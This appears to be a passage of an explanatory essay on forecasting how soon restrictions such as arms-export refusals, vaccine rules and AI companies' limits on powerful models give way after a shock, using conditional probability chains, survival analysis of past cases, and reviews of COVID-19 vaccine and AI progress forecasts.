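P(wide use after a shock) = P(S) × P(R | S) × P(E | S, R) × P(W | S, R, E)

*S* is the shock, *R* means decision-makers see the capability as a remedy, *E* is a first exception within a set time, and *W* is wide use within a further set time. The vertical bar means "given", so each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened.

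Suppose attackers black out a large part of a country's power grid. AI companies reserve their strongest hacking models for approved users, and the task is to forecast whether vetted defenders at electricity companies will get a model without cyber safeguards. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Link | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| *S*: an attack like this happens within 12 months | 5% | 5% |
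| *R*: officials and AI companies see the models mainly as a remedy | 70% | 3.5% |
| *E*: a first electricity company gets one within 30 days | 60% | 2.1% |
| *W*: most large electricity companies use one within a further 90 days | 50% | About 1% |

The whole sequence has about a 1% chance of happening, but the chance rises to 21% once the attack, which is the first step, has happened. An electricity company writing an emergency plan needs the 21% figure, because the plan only matters if there is an attack.

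The second link is easy to forget. If investigators found that the attackers had used an AI model, officials might tighten the limits, as OpenAI tightened its own after the July 2026 attack. Lowering *R* from 70% to 30% reduces the 21% estimate to 9%.

Even specialists can misjudge a shock that has already begun. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to predict the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. The experts did better than the public but still substantially underestimated the impact. Such an error would also affect the later links, since a worse emergency puts more pressure on people to lift a limit.

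The chain covers only wide use that follows an attack. Companies also widen access without a crisis, as Anthropic did in October 2026. If the chance of wide use in a year without an attack were 20%, that would add 19 percentage points to the forecast (0.95 × 0.20), compared with one point from the attack route.

Fixed time limits cause a smaller error. If the exception came on day 40 and wide use on day 100, the third link would count as a failure, even though the models had spread within 120 days. Long chains can also mislead, because ten links of 80% each multiply to only 11%. A forecaster who adds links has to check that each probability assumes that all the earlier links succeeded.

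### The dates in past cases

Earlier shocks give some idea of how long the third and fourth links take. In the table, a plus sign marks a censored case, where only a minimum is known.

| Limit | Shock | Days to first permitted use | Days to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on submarine attacks | Pearl Harbor | 0 | About 670, when torpedoes became reliable |
| German refusal to arm Ukraine | Russian invasion | 2 | No clear date |
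| Israeli checks on Lavender's target lists | Hamas attack | About 14 | No clear date |
| US limits on the Jynneos vaccine | Mpox emergency | 17 | No clear date |
| Deliberate errors in civilian GPS | Invasion of Kuwait | At most 60 | The same day |
| Google's restrictions on its chatbot | ChatGPT's launch | 68 | 161 |
| No general use of remdesivir | COVID-19 emergency | 92 | No clear date |
| British limit on bombing Germany | Declaration of war | 255 | No clear date |
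| Anthropic's two military restrictions | Pentagon ultimatum | 270+ | None |
| No general use of a COVID-19 vaccine in the US | COVID-19 emergency | 316 | 445 |
| German refusal to send Leopard 2 tanks | Russian invasion | 335 | After 396, when the first tanks arrived |
| Swiss refusal to release Gepard ammunition | Russian invasion | 1,370+ | None |
| Ukrainian ban on drones that choose human targets | Russian invasion | 1,550+ | None |
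| German refusal to send Taurus missiles | Russian invasion | 1,700+ | None |
| British and German restraint on using gas first | Declaration of war | 2,074+ | None |

Several entries depend on a judgement. The Swiss count ends with parliament's vote to relax the law in December 2025, because opponents then sought a referendum. The Ukrainian ban may have begun after the invasion, and its count excludes the unconfirmed test near Chasiv Yar. The vaccine counts as widely used once every American adult was eligible for it, on 19 April 2021 according to ABC News' *All US adults now eligible for COVID-19 vaccines* (2021).

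The last column has many gaps because governments and companies announce when they permit a use but seldom when it has become common. The table is therefore more useful for forecasting the first exception than for forecasting wide use.

### Counting the limits that held

Germany has withheld the Taurus for more than 1,700 days, and nobody knows how long the limit will last. Leaving the case out would discard one of the longest-lasting limits, but entering it as 1,700 days would wrongly treat the limit as having ended.

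The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, makes use of the part that is certain. On each day that a limit gives way, one takes the number of limits still in force and under observation just before, *nᵢ*, and the number that gave way that day, *dᵢ*. The estimated share of limits that last beyond day *t* is the product of the surviving fractions up to that day:

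S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

A censored case counts in *n* until observation ends and then drops out.

Twelve of the fifteen cases are suitable for a small example. Remdesivir and the vaccine are not, because nobody had tested them against COVID when the emergency began. The GPS case is also left out because it has no exact date, but including it at day 60 would not change the median.

| Day | Limit that gave way | In force just before | Share surviving, all 12 cases | Share surviving, only the 7 that gave way |
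|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | US submarine rules | 12 | 92% | 86% |
| 2 | German refusal to arm Ukraine | 11 | 83% | 71% |
| 14 | Israeli checks on target lists | 10 | 75% | 57% |
| 17 | US limits on Jynneos | 9 | 67% | 43% |
| 68 | Google's restrictions | 8 | 58% | 29% |
| 255 | British limit on bombing | 7 | 50% | 14% |
| 335 | German refusal to send Leopards | 5 | 40% | 0% |

The first step gives 11/12, or 92%. The second multiplies this by 10/11, which gives 10/12, or 83%. The calculation continues in the same way until day 255, when six of the twelve limits, or 50%, are left. Anthropic's restrictions drop out on day 270 because nobody has observed them for longer than that, which leaves five limits under observation. One of these ends on day 335, so the estimate falls to 50% × 4/5, or 40%.

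Based on all twelve cases, it takes an estimated 255 days for half of the limits to give way, and 40% last longer than a year. The estimate stays at 40% after that because no other limit gave way while under observation, which does not mean that the remaining limits are permanent. A forecaster who counted only the limits that gave way would expect deployment too soon, because more than half of those limits gave way within 17 days and none lasted a year.

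Four of the twelve limits, or 33%, were relaxed within 30 days. The comparable figure in the power grid example is 42%, the product of the probabilities of the second and third links. Both links belong in the comparison because in some of the twelve cases leaders did not see the capability as a remedy. The 42% forecast is a little high compared with the 33% rate, but AI companies already have procedures for vetting defenders, which should make an exception quicker.

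### Why these odds are rough

People usually measure risk by how often something happens in a well-defined set of cases. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, gives the example of an American's annual risk of dying in an earthquake, about 1 in 9 million. Crises that test a limit do not form such a set, so a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the past cases used to make the starting estimate.

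Twelve cases would be too few for a precise estimate even if they had been drawn at random. The estimated share of limits that last beyond 255 days is half, and the 95% range around it would run from about 22% to 78%. But these cases were included because historians, journalists or officials had recorded the dates, which people do more often for dramatic decisions. Someone else could reasonably have added hydroxychloroquine, which the FDA released after 58 days, or deliberate-infection trials, which waited more than a year.

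The cases are also not independent. Five of the twelve come from the war in Ukraine, and three of those are decisions by the German government. Anthropic's case may not belong in the group, because the Pentagon's ultimatum came out of a contract negotiation.

The choice of starting date can matter more than all of this. Britain lifted its limit on bombing Germany 255 days after declaring war, but only five days after Germany invaded France and the Low Countries. Counting Britain's case from the invasion lowers the median for all twelve cases from 255 days to 68. About a one-third chance of an exception within 30 days is still a reasonable starting estimate, but the details of a particular case can justify a very different one.

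### What forecasters expected of COVID-19 vaccines

Many people wrote down dates for the COVID-19 vaccines in advance, which makes it possible to see where they went wrong. In late June and early July 2020, a team led by McGill University asked 72 vaccine specialists about three milestones, and 28 took part. Kish (2020), in *McGill-CMU Study*, reports their typical answers:

| Milestone in the US or Canada | Soonest | Best estimate | Latest | What happened in the US |
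|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | Early November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March/April 2021 | December 2021 | Mid-December 2020, starting with health workers |
| The general public can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September/October 2021 | July 2022 | All adults eligible on 19 April 2021 |

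All three milestones came before the experts' typical "soonest" date. Ordinary people predicted the last milestone slightly better than the experts did. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) found that the median respondent in a sample of 1,015 Americans expected a vaccine to be available to the public in August 2021. Individual answers varied widely, so one person's guess was much less reliable than the median.

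The experts predicted public availability about 165 days too late, if one takes 1 October as their best estimate. Most of the error came from the trials, whose results they expected about 126 days too late. They then allowed about 17 days between the results and the first vaccinations of people at risk, but this took about 35. They allowed about 183 days from those vaccinations to general availability, but this took 126.

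These subtractions are approximate because the experts answered each question separately. Eligibility also did not guarantee an appointment, and Kane and colleagues place general availability in late spring. If late May is the fairer date, the experts were nearly right about the last stage. With either date, their largest mistake was in predicting how soon researchers would have evidence, rather than how regulators would respond to it.

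Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, were also too pessimistic at first. In May 2020, those at the company Good Judgment gave a 9% chance that a vaccine would be widely available before April 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). Saloni Dattani, writing in UnHerd (2020), puts the May figure at 5%, rising to 70% by September and 98% by December. The two May figures may come from different days or slightly different questions.

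Some of this rise was justified, since trials had produced promising results by then. But Dattani argues that there were already good reasons for optimism in the spring, including record funding and trials that ran several phases in parallel. She thinks forecasters relied too much on cautious statements from experts and on how long vaccines take in "peacetime". They were forecasting an emergency from a reference class that didn't include any.

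*Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, 2021) combined forecasts about COVID-19 vaccines from ten specialists and eleven of the best forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus. In June 2020 the group's median date for a first approval in the United States or the EU was May 2021. By September its median date for a US emergency authorisation was January 2021, and the FDA issued one on 11 December 2020. The paper calls the group's prediction of FDA approval accurate, which is fair for the September forecast but not for the earlier ones.

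Forecasters can also choose the wrong milestone. In *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) drew on interviews with 16 experts and estimated a 50% chance that a vaccine would be good enough for a strict regulator's approval by the end of April 2021. Their model deliberately excluded emergency authorisations, the route by which Americans got their first vaccines. It did include conditional approvals, and the EU issued one on 21 December 2020, more than four months before the model's 50% date.

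### How forecasts of AI turned out

Forecasters have made a similar mistake about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress. AI experts were closer but still too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, what they promised within six months mostly arrived in six to 18 months.

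The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI proof that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. He attributes his error partly to choosing a figure between the old trend and the new one, because in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration would last.

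Forecasts of AI's effects on society were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. But superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had already passed $100 billion by July.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports less flattering results for the "loudest" public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four all predicted too much too soon, and three of them were about AI taking over work from programmers, radiologists or office staff. Five hand-picked predictions are weak evidence about forecasters in general, but they fit Todd's results quite well,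 since AI has done better than expected on tests while changing workplaces more slowly than its promoters said.

Todd scored forecasts of what AI can do and how much people use it, but not of when someone will lift a limit. His results matter to the chain mainly because more people have something to hold back when capabilities arrive early. They also suggest that rivals may match a restricted model, and so weaken the limit, sooner than its maker expects.

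### Do forecasters err more on decisions or on production?

The vaccine programme is good evidence that production is hard to forecast. In December 2020 its chief scientist, Moncef Slaoui, expected AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson to supply 150 to 200 million doses in the first quarter of 2021, according to Fortune's *U.S. plan to vaccinate most Americans by summer* (2020). The FDA had authorised only three vaccines by the end of March, according to Good Judgment Open's *How many COVID-19 vaccines will be approved and/or authorized for emergency use* (2020), and AstraZeneca's was not one of them. So part of what looks like an error in forecasting production was an error in forecasting whether regulators would have grounds to approve the vaccine.

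Forecasters can also be too pessimistic about production. The group that McAndrew and colleagues surveyed expected an approved vaccine to reach 100,000 people in September 2021, four or five months after they expected approval. A vaccine actually reached that many people in the same month it was approved, because manufacturers had started making doses before approval.

Official decisions are sometimes fairly predictable by comparison. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) reviews nine forecasts from early in the pandemic about the reopening of entertainment, sport, travel and education. It rates eight of them exceptionally accurate, although the company was assessing its own forecasts.

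The opposing argument is that a forecast of the decision can miss by much more than a forecast of the delay that follows. Among the fifteen cases, the first permission took from a few hours to more than five years. In the cases with dates for what followed, the further delay ranged from none to about 22 months. Germany took 335 days to agree to send Leopards and 61 more to deliver the first ones. A forecaster who doubled or halved the delivery time would have been off by at most 61 days, while one who expected Germany to agree in the first month would have been off by more than 300.

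Decisions can also be hard to define. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reports that on 10 October 2026 traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. Dario Amodei later disclosed a training delay, but whether it counts as a pause depends on the wording of the bet. Whether or not it counts, a single forecast of 40% would not be clearly right or wrong.

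For AI models, the argument about decisions is stronger. Supplying a finished model to more customers takes little time, so most of the uncertainty is about whether and when its maker will agree. For vaccines, tanks and chips, a forecaster has to take both the decision and the supply seriously, though the vaccine experts' largest error was about the testing that came before both.

### Signs that a limit is about to go

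Some preparations are visible before a limit is lifted. Each sign below has preceded a release, but each has also been present while a limit stayed in place.

| Sign | Before a release | While a limit held |
|---|---|---|
| An exception or waiver is already on the books | Germany's coalition agreement allowed individual arms exports, and ministers used this two days after the invasion | The same agreement would have allowed Taurus missiles |
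| Users have trained with the capability | British bomber crews had prepared to attack Germany | British and German forces had prepared for a gas war |
| Somebody has a request pending | Estonia had waited more than a month for permission to send howitzers | Ukraine asked for Taurus missiles in May 2023 |
| A rival or ally already uses or supplies it | Google released its chatbot after ChatGPT | Anthropic kept its restrictions after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon |

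A sign is informative only if it is more common before releases than in cases where the limit holds. One can express this in odds:

new odds = old odds × (how often the sign precedes a release ÷ how often it appears when a limit holds)

Suppose the chance of an exception within 30 days is one in three, or odds of 1 to 2. If pending requests were twice as common before releases as in cases with no release, seeing one would raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The factor of two is only an illustration, since nobody has counted these signs across enough cases to measure it.

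Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. People who have trained with a capability are more likely to request it, so training and a request together are weaker evidence than two unrelated signs. In the power grid example, a forecaster could check whether electricity companies had joined a trusted access programme, practised with its models and applied for a less restricted version. If they had done all three before the attack, the first exception might take only hours. Other signs may be hidden, because the Pentagon can report a waiver to Congress in secret.

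Forecasters can also learn from the reasons officials give for refusing. Chancellor Scholz refused to have Germany send battle tanks on its own, so the event to watch for was an American promise of tanks. A vague condition, like the one Anthropic set for releasing a Mythos-class model, gives outsiders no such event.
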